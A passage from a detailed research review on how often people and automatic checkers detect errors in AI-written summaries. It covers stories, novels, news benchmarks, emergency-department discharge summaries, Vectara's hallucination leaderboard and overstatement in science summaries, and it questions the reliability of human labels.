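| GPT-4-aided annotators | 50 (83%) | 15 (42%) |

The two zeros arise because the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if either the annotators or the experts flagged it, so neither group could raise a false alarm. Only the GPT-4-aided group could, which makes the comparison of balanced accuracy unfair to it. It scored 71%, compared with 79% for the annotators and 86% for the experts.

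The merging rule also resolves some real disagreements without further review. The experts had discussed and passed 11 summaries that the annotators flagged, and the merged labels count all 11 as expert misses. If the annotators were wrong about some of these, they did raise false alarms, and the experts' detection rate is higher than 72%.

Still, nearly a quarter of the GPT-4-aided group's flags were wrong, and the researchers had to check them all, so the group was useful mainly for finding possible errors. It alone caught six of the unfaithful summaries, the experts alone caught four, and the annotators alone two. (In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, people who filtered possible errors flagged by a model likewise raised the number of known errors in an existing dataset by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.) Each procedure caught unfaithful summaries that the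 other two missed, so the merged labels probably miss some errors too, which would make the true detection rates lower than those in the table.

The annotators' 58% is about twice the 27% that OpenAI's unaided labelers achieved, but several differences in the tasks favoured the annotators. The stories averaged 767 words, about half the length of OpenAI's shortest texts, and the annotators had to judge every sentence. As with SummEdits, they got credit for flagging an unfaithful summary whatever their reason. The 58% also comes from three people's combined votes rather than from one person reading alone.

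### Did errors become harder to detect?

Subbiah and colleagues base their claim about model generations on the annotators' labels, before merging. They observe that later models had more hard unfaithful summaries and earlier models more easy ones, and they expect errors to go on getting harder to detect. Adding up their counts for each group gives the following:

| Annotators' labels | Earlier models (33 summaries) | Later models (63 summaries) |
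|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 (27%) | 5 (8%) |
| Hard | 6 (18%) | 15 (24%) |
| Hard share of unfaithful summaries | 40% | 75% |

The share of errors that were hard to detect almost doubled in the later models' summaries, mostly because easy errors became rare. The chance that a summary contained a hard error rose only from 18% to 24%.

Even the change in the hard share could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a two-sided p of about 0.08, meaning that a split at least this unlikely would occur about 8% of the time if the two groups did not differ. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test assumes that the summaries are independent, and they are not. Three models summarised each story, and a misleading story can cause errors in all three summaries, as the conversation at the grave did.

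The trend also looks different for each company. Among OpenAI's models, the share of summaries with hard errors rose from 3 of 22 (14%) to 13 of 42 (31%). Among Anthropic's, it fell from 3 of 11 (27%) to 2 of 21 (10%), and Claude-3 had no easy errors. OpenAI's models therefore account for all of the increase in hard errors, and Anthropic's for all of the drop in prevalence. Neither pattern is firm with so few summaries per company, but they don't suggest a general rule about newer models.

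A more basic problem with using these labels to study detection is that a "hard" error is one that two of the three annotators caught. The table leaves out errors that only one annotator or none noticed, and those matter most to the claim.

The merged labels include many of those missing errors. Subbiah and colleagues report how each procedure performed on the two groups, and from their percentages one can work out the detection rates:

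| Merged labels | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 25 of 33 (76%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Caught by annotators | 15 of 25 (60%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Caught by experts | 18 of 25 (72%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Caught by GPT-4-aided annotators | 21 of 25 (84%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Unfaithful and missed by annotators, as a share of all summaries | 10 of 33 (30%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |

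Detection hardly changed under any of the three procedures. Error prevalence was 20 points lower in the later models' summaries, so the undetected error rate fell too, from 30% to 24% for the annotators and from 21% to 16% for the experts.

The counts are too small to show that detection stayed the same. For the annotators, the data are compatible with any change from a fall of about 28 points to a rise of about 22. Detection could also have fallen without the merged labels showing it, if all three procedures missed more of the later models' errors.

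When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 whether each summary was consistent with its story, it flagged 14 of the 25 unfaithful summaries by the earlier models but only 7 of the 35 by the later ones. It also flagged a smaller share of the faithful summaries (4 of 28, down from 3 of 8), so it was more likely to pass a later summary whether or not it was faithful. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote a third of the later summaries and may repeat its own misreadings when it checks them. Errors can become harder for a model to detect without becoming noticeably harder for people, so a study that uses a model in place of human readers could report a decline in detection that doesn't occur among people.

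The later models summarised different stories from the earlier ones. These stories were longer, averaging 849 words compared with 610, and the later models' summaries were also longer, at 149 words compared with 120. Longer summaries have more room for errors, and longer stories take more work to check, so both differences probably put the later models at a disadvantage. If all six models had summarised the same stories, the later ones might have come out further ahead.

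The two "generations" are also close in age. GPT-4 is in the later group, although OpenAI released it in March 2023, four months before Anthropic released Claude 2, which is in the earlier group. ChatGPT originally ran on GPT-3.5, so one of the later models may be only an updated version of one of the earlier ones. Even a clear result from this comparison would be weak evidence about the much larger differences between these models and those of 2026.

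### Missed errors and differences of interpretation

An annotator who accepts a sentence that two others reject may have missed something or may have understood the sentence differently. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies such disagreements in the same 96 summaries. Two of the researchers classified each of the 568 sentences as objective or as subjective, meaning that its faithfulness depends on how one reads it. Most of the sentences labelled unfaithful were subjective.

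In one example, a summary describes an alien abduction, while the story mentions only strange figures. Many people find "aliens" a fair inference, but others object that the story never confirms it. Deliberate mysteries like this were the least common source of ambiguity, though. More often, the model used a word that was close to the story's meaning but didn't quite match it. In other cases, it assumed a minor detail or skipped part of the explanation for an event.

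Annotators also disagree about summaries written by people. The team asked graduate students to summarise 15 of the stories, and new annotators judged the students' sentences alongside the models'. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of the human-written sentences and 73% of the model-written ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite doubtful sentences to stay closer to the story. Unanimous verdicts rose from 36% to 57%, and the share of sentences that most annotators considered faithful rose from 20% to 89%. Vague wording was therefore a large part of the problem, but annotators still disagreed about many of the rewritten sentences. In a separate test with sentences designed to be unambiguous, annotators were unanimous only 56% of the time, and the researchers attribute many of the disagreements to annotators' mistakes.

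This makes the rise in hard errors more difficult to interpret. If later models paraphrase more freely or draw more inferences, annotators will disagree about more of their sentences, and the hard share will rise even if the errors are no harder to notice. A reader who knowingly accepts "aliens" has not been misled about the story, unlike a reader who believes in the 15 silver coins, but under the merged labels both count as having missed an error.

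### Books and more recent models

No later study appears to have measured whether people catch a smaller share of the errors in story or book summaries as models improve. Recent work on long fiction mostly tests how well models summarise or how well automatic checkers detect errors, and it uses human readers to supply or confirm the labels.

Summaries of whole books are harder to check, since few annotators will read a novel to do it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recently published books, nearly all of them novels. GPT-4 split the summaries by five models into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim with a searchable copy of the book beside them. Checking the five summaries of one book took them about 11 hours. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful and 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

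For two of the books, the team found a second person who had read them. The two readers' labels matched on 91% of 115 claims, but kappa was only 0.62, because most claims were faithful. The study's only labels are the readers' own judgements, so it doesn't measure how often readers detect errors.

It does show how checking a book differs from checking a one-page story. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about a theme was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no single passage contradicted them. People who ask for a summary of a book usually haven't read it, so they would have great difficulty finding such errors by searching the text.

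*LongNovel* (2026) covers texts of up to about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel. Some of its flawed summaries contain natural errors by GPT-4o and two other models, while others are human-written summaries in which newer models planted errors. Two researchers checked 204 of the summaries with no time limit, and their agreement was 0.90. But they saw each flawed summary next to a faithful counterpart and knew that one of the two was wrong. This made the task much easier than judging a single summary, as the marked changes did for the SummEdits annotators, so the figure is weak evidence of how well ordinary readers detect errors.

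In the benchmark, automatic checkers had particular trouble with summaries that put events in the wrong order, so it would be worth testing people on this type of error. GPT-5.2 caught up to 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of chronology errors. The two researchers also agreed less about chronology than about any other type of error, although their kappa for it was still 0.82.

Studies of newer models' summaries have asked other questions. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared 5,400 summaries of 150 novels, written by models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those on Wikipedia. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise well-known books better from the full text or from memory. Summaries from the full text were usually rated better, though not for *Hamlet* or *Ulysses* in many of the tests. Language models judged the summaries,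 and the researchers suggest that human experts should check the results. Liu and colleagues had people rate the faithfulness of summaries by five recent models, and every model's ratings differed significantly from those of human-written summaries. But these ratings can't show how many errors the raters missed.

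## Errors that human labels miss in standard benchmarks

In the story study, three careful annotators passed 25 unfaithful summaries, which were found only because other people checked the same texts in different ways. Researchers seldom recheck the labels in standard benchmarks, the shared sets of examples used to score summarisers and automatic error detectors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) re-examined four of these benchmarks in *Averaging Bias*. They suspected that annotators pass a summary when most of its sentences are right, even if one is wrong.

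### Testing the any-sentence rule

A summary is unfaithful if the source does not support even one of its sentences. If each sentence scores 1 when supported and 0 when not, the summary's correct label is the lowest score. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence is therefore labeled 0, or unfaithful. Its mean score is 0.67, though, and an annotator who goes by a general impression might well pass it.

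Most benchmarks record a single verdict per summary, so readers can't tell from the labels which rule the annotators followed. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer it using five fairly small, freely downloadable language models as judges (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B). Each judge received the source and one summary sentence at a time and answered 1 or 0. The researchers then correlated the minimum and the mean of each summary's scores with its human label. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. If annotators follow the any-sentence rule and the judges are accurate, the minimum should match the labels better than the mean does.

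AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 news summaries. AggreFact-Other has 644 texts, more than half of them from answers to questions. The 563 summaries in DiverSumm average more than eight sentences and cover reports, research papers, meetings and news. HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries.

| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges for which the mean fits better | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
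| Summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges flagged the same or different sentences | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged sentences that a reviewer confirmed as unfaithful | 10 of 13 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias. With the largest judge, the labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum on HaluEval (0.47 versus 0.39), but the gap was smaller on AggreFact-CNN (0.41 versus 0.39).

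### Could the judges' own errors explain the result?

Judge errors distort the minimum more than the mean. One false flag on a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. A judge that errs on 10% of sentences will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 27% of such summaries. The mean could therefore fit better even if every annotator followed the any-sentence rule.

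Zhang and colleagues calculated how error-prone a judge could be before this happened. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks any error rate below 50% was acceptable. To estimate the actual rates, they labelled every sentence in 25 random summaries from each benchmark without seeing the judges' answers. The judges disagreed with these labels on 10% to 29% of sentences and stayed under the limit on every benchmark, but the samples were small. According to the paper's text, the 95% confidence intervals are also below the limits, but in its table they extend above the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other.

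The limits also depend on the assumption that each sentence's faithfulness is independent of its neighbours'. Suppose instead that half of all two-sentence summaries are entirely faithful, the other half are entirely unfaithful, and annotators label all of them correctly. A judge that errs on 20% of sentences, the average on AggreFact-Other, would then give correlations of 0.63 for the minimum and 0.73 for the mean. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of between 0.03 and 0.11 on that benchmark, so judge errors alone could account for them.

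The software that split AggreFact-Other's texts into sentences also often produced fragments, and the reviewer could not judge 54% of the pieces. That left 28 usable sentences in 25 texts, so most texts had only one, and for those the minimum and the mean are the same. Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum, which passes a text if even one sentence is faithful. It fitted this benchmark's labels better than the minimum for all five judges, although no careful annotator would label texts that way. This is most likely because the judges flagged too many sentences as unfaithful, which they were instructed to do when in doubt.

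HaluEval treats 10,000 summaries published with news articles as faithful and pairs each with a false version written by ChatGPT. Its labels are not human verdicts, so they can't show how annotators behave. The 14% in the table refers to errors in the published summaries, which nobody had checked for the benchmark.

This leaves AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where the judges split three to two. On AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations never differ by more than about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues point out that small gaps don't prove the labels are sound, because in their simulation even a perfect judge showed a gap of only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of annotators' verdicts came from averaging. That is a fair defence of their hypothesis, but it also means the test can hardly confirm or refute it on these two benchmarks.

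### Errors in summaries that annotators passed

The manual review is better evidence that labels miss errors, whatever the reason. For each benchmark, a reviewer checked up to 25 summaries that were labeled "faithful" but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. The reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, while the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title. Some of the other errors would not mislead anyone, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news that was left over from a web page.

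The researchers did the review themselves and covered only 69 summaries. The screen hid the judges' answers, but the researchers were asked to label only sentences that all five judges had flagged, which revealed the answers. Three of the five judges also belong to one model family, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models.

On AggreFact-CNN, the benchmark closest to ordinary news summarisation, the review found errors in only 1% or 2% of the summaries that annotators had passed, assuming that 2% were flagged and about three-quarters of the flags were right. The true share is probably higher, since an error counted only if all five judges caught it. In the random sample, the reviewer found a mixture of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of AggreFact-CNN summaries, compared with an average of 14% for the judges.

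Averaging doesn't explain all the missed errors either. For over a third of AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors, and AggreFact then applied the any-sentence rule to those marks. If an error is missing from those labels, annotators either overlooked it or accepted it.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found the same in QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries in which three experts had judged every sentence separately. Two of the researchers reviewed the 41 summaries on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. The share of summaries labeled unfaithful rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. Judging from the published percentages, the researchers changed 16 labels from faithful to unfaithful and 6 the other way. By the new labels, the experts had missed 16 of 132 unfaithful summaries, or 12%. This figure may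 be too high, because the reviewers read the models' reasons before deciding, or too low, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models agreed with the experts.

Annotators who judge one sentence at a time may still not check everything in it. Zhang and colleagues split sentences that people had labelled into about five claims each. Annotators had passed one sentence that reported unanimous support for a resolution, although the source said only that "the ayes have it". In two collections, all five judges rejected at least one claim in 14% and 10% of the sentences that people had passed, but a reviewer agreed with the judges in only 9 of 20 cases.

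Human labels can also flag errors that are not there. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, rechecked examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including 94 from AggreFact-CNN. Among the AggreFact-CNN examples, the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62 and the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. The sample originally had equal numbers of both labels, so mistaken flags are probably overrepresented compared with the full benchmark. Still, most corrections went in the opposite direction from what averaging bias would predict.

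Crowd workers checking hotel summaries for *Real-World Summarization* wrongly flagged text even more often. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in slightly over half of the 60 marked passages they reviewed. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a piece of information in the source marked it as invented.

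### Disagreement without oversight

Some of these disputed verdicts, like many of those on the story summaries, may reflect different readings of a sentence. For example, Zhang and colleagues confirmed an error in a sentence that says a commentator thinks Hillary Clinton must convince voters of her authenticity. The commentator's article discusses her strengths and challenges but does not single out authenticity in those words. Whether the summary invented that claim or paraphrased the article is a matter of judgement.

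Such cases may outnumber plain mistakes. Seo and colleagues inspected 344 examples in which at least one of four language models had disagreed with the human label and given reasons that three model judges accepted. They classed 117 of the labels as wrong and 159 as ambiguous, and in the remaining 68 the models were at fault. Most of the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect statements in the source and from wording with several meanings. About a fifth of it depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. (The 344 came from a filtered sample of 1,749, and Seo and colleagues warn against applying their rates to the full benchmarks.)

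Ding and colleagues designed their labels to separate such cases from real errors. Besides the contradicting, fabricated and out-dependent sentences described earlier, they label sentences as explicitly supported if they restate something in the document, and as implicitly supported if they follow from it without appearing there. Sentences that state no fact have their own label, and "ambiguous" covers sentences whose verdict depends on how one reads them. For example, one summary said that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is read as the year of the protests, but not if it is read as the year of the move.

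The dataset uses documents from FaithBench but not its labels, and adds summaries by newer models, including GPT-5, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. One graduate student labelled each sentence and another reviewed the label. If the document alone didn't support a sentence, the annotator searched the web, and could label the sentence "out-dependent" only by citing a reliable page that filled the gap. To label a sentence unfaithful, the annotator had to give evidence from the document and explain the reasoning. Five language models then judged the sentences not labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the students reconsidered a label whenever any model disagreed with it.

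In the end, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported, 13% were implicitly supported, 9% were out-dependent, 15% were unfaithful and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Whether out-dependent sentences count as errors matters more under the any-sentence rule, because the summaries average about five sentences. If the unfaithful sentences fell at random, 56% of summaries would contain at least one, and 75% would contain an error if out-dependent sentences also counted. The real shares are probably lower because errors cluster in the weaker models' summaries. Of the sentences Qwen3-8B wrote, 32% were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

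These results don't show how many of the errors that annotators let through in other benchmarks were grey cases, but they do mean that disputed labels can't all be assumed to be oversights. Differences of interpretation often can explain why annotators accepted added background or loose paraphrase, but they don't easily explain missed errors in numbers, such as Barcelona's six points.

### One sentence under two rules

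One passage in the collection describes the shortlist for the Booker Prize, a British literary award, and mentions that the prize is in its 46th year. A model's summary calls it the 2014 shortlist, and all the original annotators accepted the date. Ding and colleagues relabelled the summary as out-dependent, because a reader has to know from elsewhere which year the 46th prize was awarded.

Researchers currently use rules that conflict on whether the added year is an error. *AgenticSum* (2026), which deals with clinical summaries, instructs its automatic checker to reject any statement that requires inference or medical knowledge, and by that standard the year is an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators did not penalise additions they could verify as true, so they would have accepted the year. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) also allows modest inferences,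 and when a person flags one that an automatic detector does not, it attributes the disagreement to noise in the human labels.

The choice changes both error prevalence and the detection rate, even though the summaries and the reader stay the same. Suppose 15 of 100 summaries contain a clear error and the reader flags 9 of them. Another 10 have no clear error but include a sentence like the one about the Booker Prize, and the reader passes them all.

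| | Outside knowledge not allowed | Outside knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence | 25% | 15% |
| Detection rate | 9 of 25 (36%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Undetected error rate | 16% | 6% |

A more suspicious reader who flags all ten borderline summaries would detect 76% of errors under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, the detection rate would stay at 60% and the ten flags would count as false alarms, giving a false-alarm rate of 12%. The first reader does better under the lenient rule and the second does better under the strict rule, so a detection rate means little unless the study states which additions it allows.

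### What this does to comparisons over time

If annotators tend to pass mostly correct summaries, a model whose errors are isolated will look cleaner than it is. Suppose that annotators catch 90% of summaries with several errors but only 40% of those with one. An ordinary reader catches 80% and 30%, and never catches one that the annotators missed. The newer model makes fewer errors, and most of its flawed summaries contain just one:

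| Out of 100 summaries | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| With several errors | 30 | 10 |
| With one error | 10 | 20 |
| Unfaithful in fact | 40 | 30 |
| Unfaithful according to the labels | 31 | 17 |
| True detection rate | 27 of 40 (68%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Detection rate measured against the labels | 27 of 31 (87%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

In this invented example, prevalence falls by a quarter, but the labels show it falling by almost half. The reader's detection rate drops by 21 points, and the study would report a drop of only 5. Zhang and colleagues did not compare older and newer models, so nobody knows how large the distortion is in practice.

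Faulty labels also distort the scores of the automatic checkers that researchers might use instead of people. If annotators miss a single bad sentence and label the summary correct, a checker that flags the sentence is marked wrong. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for checking facts, fell from second to fifth among nine checkers.

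A strict rule on outside knowledge can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, making a newer model look worse. In the collection by Ding and colleagues, 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. Another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, the same share as for DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 10% for all the models together. Counting these as errors raises GPT-5's rate to 22%. A model that adds more true background than its predecessor could therefore appear less faithful, and readers who accept that background could appear to have become less careful.

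## How often older and newer models' summaries contain errors

The rate of undetected errors is the rate of errors multiplied by the share that readers miss, so a fall in detection matters less if models also make fewer errors. In the cleanest comparison, two OpenAI models summarised the same 100 hospital visits, and the newer one made fewer errors. Comparisons across more models don't show steady improvement, partly because the texts, the checkers and the definition of an error vary.

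### Two models and the same emergency visits

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 100 visits drawn at random from about 202,000 in a San Francisco hospital's records. For each visit, both models wrote a discharge summary from the emergency doctor's note, with instructions to add nothing that was not in the note.

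Two doctors training in emergency medicine independently compared each summary with the note, covering ten parts of the visit such as allergies, test results and the plan for further care. They recorded an inaccuracy if the note contradicted the summary, a hallucination if the summary stated something the note didn't address, and an omission if they thought the summary should have included a missing detail. They explained each error in writing and settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior doctor deciding if necessary. Before discussion, they agreed 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of error, but these percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement.

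| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Inaccuracies fell by almost three-quarters and hallucinations by a third, while the small difference in omissions could easily be chance. Omissions don't make a summary unfaithful, so prevalence in the strict sense counts only inaccuracies and hallucinations. The researchers don't report how many summaries had at least one of these errors, but from their figures, the share must be between 42% and 52% for GPT-4 and between 64% and 90% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Prevalence therefore fell by at least 12 percentage points.

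GPT-4's summaries may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter. Their median length was 235 words, compared with 370 for GPT-3.5-turbo. That is about a third shorter, and the share with hallucinations was also about a third lower, so GPT-4 may have invented just as much per sentence. The drop in inaccuracies is probably too steep for length alone to explain.

The 42% also overstates how often GPT-4 would invent things in normal use. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, sometimes along with medical information, and the model's most common hallucination was to fill in one of these gaps. In one summary it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. Other hallucinations were standard advice about when to come back to hospital, often suitable for the patient but absent from the note. When the researchers did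 not count gap-filling or invented follow-up advice as errors, the share of GPT-4's summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%. They give this adjusted figure only for GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the same adjustment would widen or narrow the difference between the models.

A senior doctor rated the potential harm of GPT-4's errors on a scale from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70 and hallucinations 0.42. If inaccuracies were also the more harmful kind of error in GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries, then the more harmful kind declined most. Both models are now old, and later audits of AI medical scribes looked at other systems.

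### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has ranked models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations since 2023. The company sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, and it uses its own detector to produce the ranking:

1. Each model summarises the same set of articles. The instructions limit the summary to a fifth of the article's length and forbid the model to infer anything or use its own knowledge.
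2. The detector, called HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.
3. The published rate is the share of summaries below 0.5, leaving out articles that the model declined to summarise. A separate "answer rate" records how often it declined.

Since no person checks the summaries, the published rate is the share that the detector flags. In the earlier notation, this is pd + (1 − p)f, where d and f now describe HHEM instead of a human reader. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a free version of HHEM on four collections with human labels. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Vectara, yet they reported weak results for the detector. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries ranged from 53% to 77%.

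With a detector of that quality, models with very different shares of flawed summaries can get the same published rate. Suppose HHEM catches 55% of a model's flawed summaries and wrongly flags 4% of its faithful ones. A published rate of 10% would mean that about 12% of the summaries are flawed. If HHEM catches only 30% and wrongly flags 2%, the same published rate would mean that about 29% are flawed. Both cases fall within the range that Tamber and colleagues measured, although the version Vectara sells may be more accurate. If newer models make errors that HHEM finds harder to detect, their published rates will fall even if their summaries are no better.

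The test has also changed. The original set had 1,000 articles with a median length of only 217 words, and leading models' scores had bunched together. Around November 2025, Vectara replaced it with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Rates were generally much higher on the new set, as Vectara had expected. The detector seems to have changed too. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed HHEM-2.1 in August 2025, while DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* describes a version updated in May 2026 that uses HHEM-2.3. Comparing a 2024 model's old rate with a 2026 model's new one would therefore be meaningless.

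On the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate in Vectara's announcement, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which was far more capable on most tasks, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

So a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a lower error rate. The strict instructions may be part of the reason. Ding and colleagues' labels showed that GPT-5 often adds background that is true but not in the document, which is an error under Vectara's rules. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations altogether by repeating parts of the article word for word. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may stay closer to the text, which helps a reader who wants a faithful summary but is not evidence that the model understands the article better.

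### Why FaithBench rates are so high

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from articles in Vectara's original test set, keeping those on which automatic detectors disagreed most about the models' summaries. The version that Tamber and colleagues used has 75 articles, each summarised by ten models. Annotators judged by majority vote that 53% of the 750 summaries contained a clear, unwelcome error and 27% had no questionable or unsupported content.

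A collection of summaries on which detectors disagree is useful for finding the detectors' weaknesses, because it omits the easy cases. But it also contains a larger share of flawed summaries than the models normally produce, because detectors agree most often on plainly faithful ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries are flawed, and that detectors disagree about 50 of the flawed summaries and 90 of the 900 faithful ones. The collection would then have an error rate of about 36%, although the models' true rate is 10%.

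Tamber and colleagues built an automatic judge, FaithJudge, that uses these human labels. To assess a new model, they have it summarise an article that other models have already summarised. They then ask another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, whether the new summary contains a hallucination, and give it the article, the older summaries and the annotators' notes on the errors in those summaries.

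Methods for detecting errors do considerably better when given examples of errors from summaries of the same article. On clear cases, FaithJudge, which uses such examples, caught 322 of 396 flawed summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best method without examples. It did worse on the grey cases, and its balanced accuracy fell to 78% when questionable statements and harmless additions counted as errors.

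The researchers also ran FaithJudge on news articles from another labelled collection, RAGTruth. The same models did much better there:

| Summaries that FaithJudge flagged | 72 FaithBench articles | 150 RAGTruth articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 38% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25% | 9% |

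Even the RAGTruth error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news, because Tamber and colleagues left out articles that all the previously tested models had summarized without error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on the hard articles but not on the easier ones. Newer models may improve mainly on difficult texts, or the judge may be too inaccurate to detect improvement on easier ones. If FaithJudge raises false alarms on RAGTruth about as often as on FaithBench, those false alarms could account for nearly all of the 9% and hide a real difference between the models.

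FaithJudge could also skew comparisons between older and newer models. Its examples come from older models' errors, so they help most when a new model misreads an article in the same way. They may not help FaithJudge catch new kinds of mistakes, in which case it would underestimate the new model's error rate. To check this, someone would have to label summaries by the newest models.

*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives overall error rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, but these combine summaries with answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. In the earlier FaithJudge results, the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors in 6 of 150 business descriptions and GPT-4o in 30. These descriptions accounted for more than half of Gemini's lead over GPT-4o. On the RAGTruth news summaries, the number of summaries with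 errors differed by only one between the two models.

### Overstatement in summaries of science

Newer models appear to be worse than older ones for one kind of error, overstatement. Over a year, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, six of the ten models they tested systematically exaggerated the original claims, and the rate of inaccurate conclusions reached 73%. The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to make broad generalisations about the same texts.

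Newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse overall than older ones. The Claude models were an exception and were the most accurate. The study dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026 models.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, overgeneralised conclusions became nearly twice as likely. They don't know why. One explanation they offer for why models overgeneralise at all is that people who rate answers during a model's training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable, but this doesn't explain why asking for accuracy would make the problem worse.

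More specific instructions may work better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest telling the model to report findings indirectly and in the past tense. When Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries, human raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 74% of the time if the models had received a one-sentence request. This fell to 68% if the models had detailed instructions, which for most of the texts included a ban on adding information, and to 64% if they also checked and revised their drafts. These are modest gains on 120 texts, and the raters did not count overstatements separately. Still, they suggest that the problem is vague requests for accuracy rather than instructions in general.

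Taken together, the hospital and science studies suggest that models can make fewer false or invented statements without becoming more careful about the scope of a claim. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different models and texts, and neither counted both kinds of error in the same summaries. But if the pattern is real, it would affect detection as well as prevalence. Suppose readers catch 60% of summaries with an invented fact but only 20% of those with an overstatement, and no summary has both:

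| Out of 100 summaries | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| With an invented fact | 30 | 10 |
| With an overstatement | 10 | 20 |
| Flawed and caught | 20 | 10 |
| Flawed and missed | 20 | 20 |

The share of summaries with errors falls from 40% to 30%, and the overall detection rate falls from 50% to 33%, so readers miss as many flawed summaries as before. Neither kind of error has become harder to notice, but the newer model makes more errors of the kind that readers always tended to miss. A study that reported only the two overall rates could lead people to conclude that the same kinds of error are harder to notice in the newer model's summaries.

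### Are models more faithful than people?

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, claimed that models had already overtaken human writers. They collected texts published after the models' training data ended, 50 for each of five tasks, and had annotators count the sentences containing hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and in human ones:

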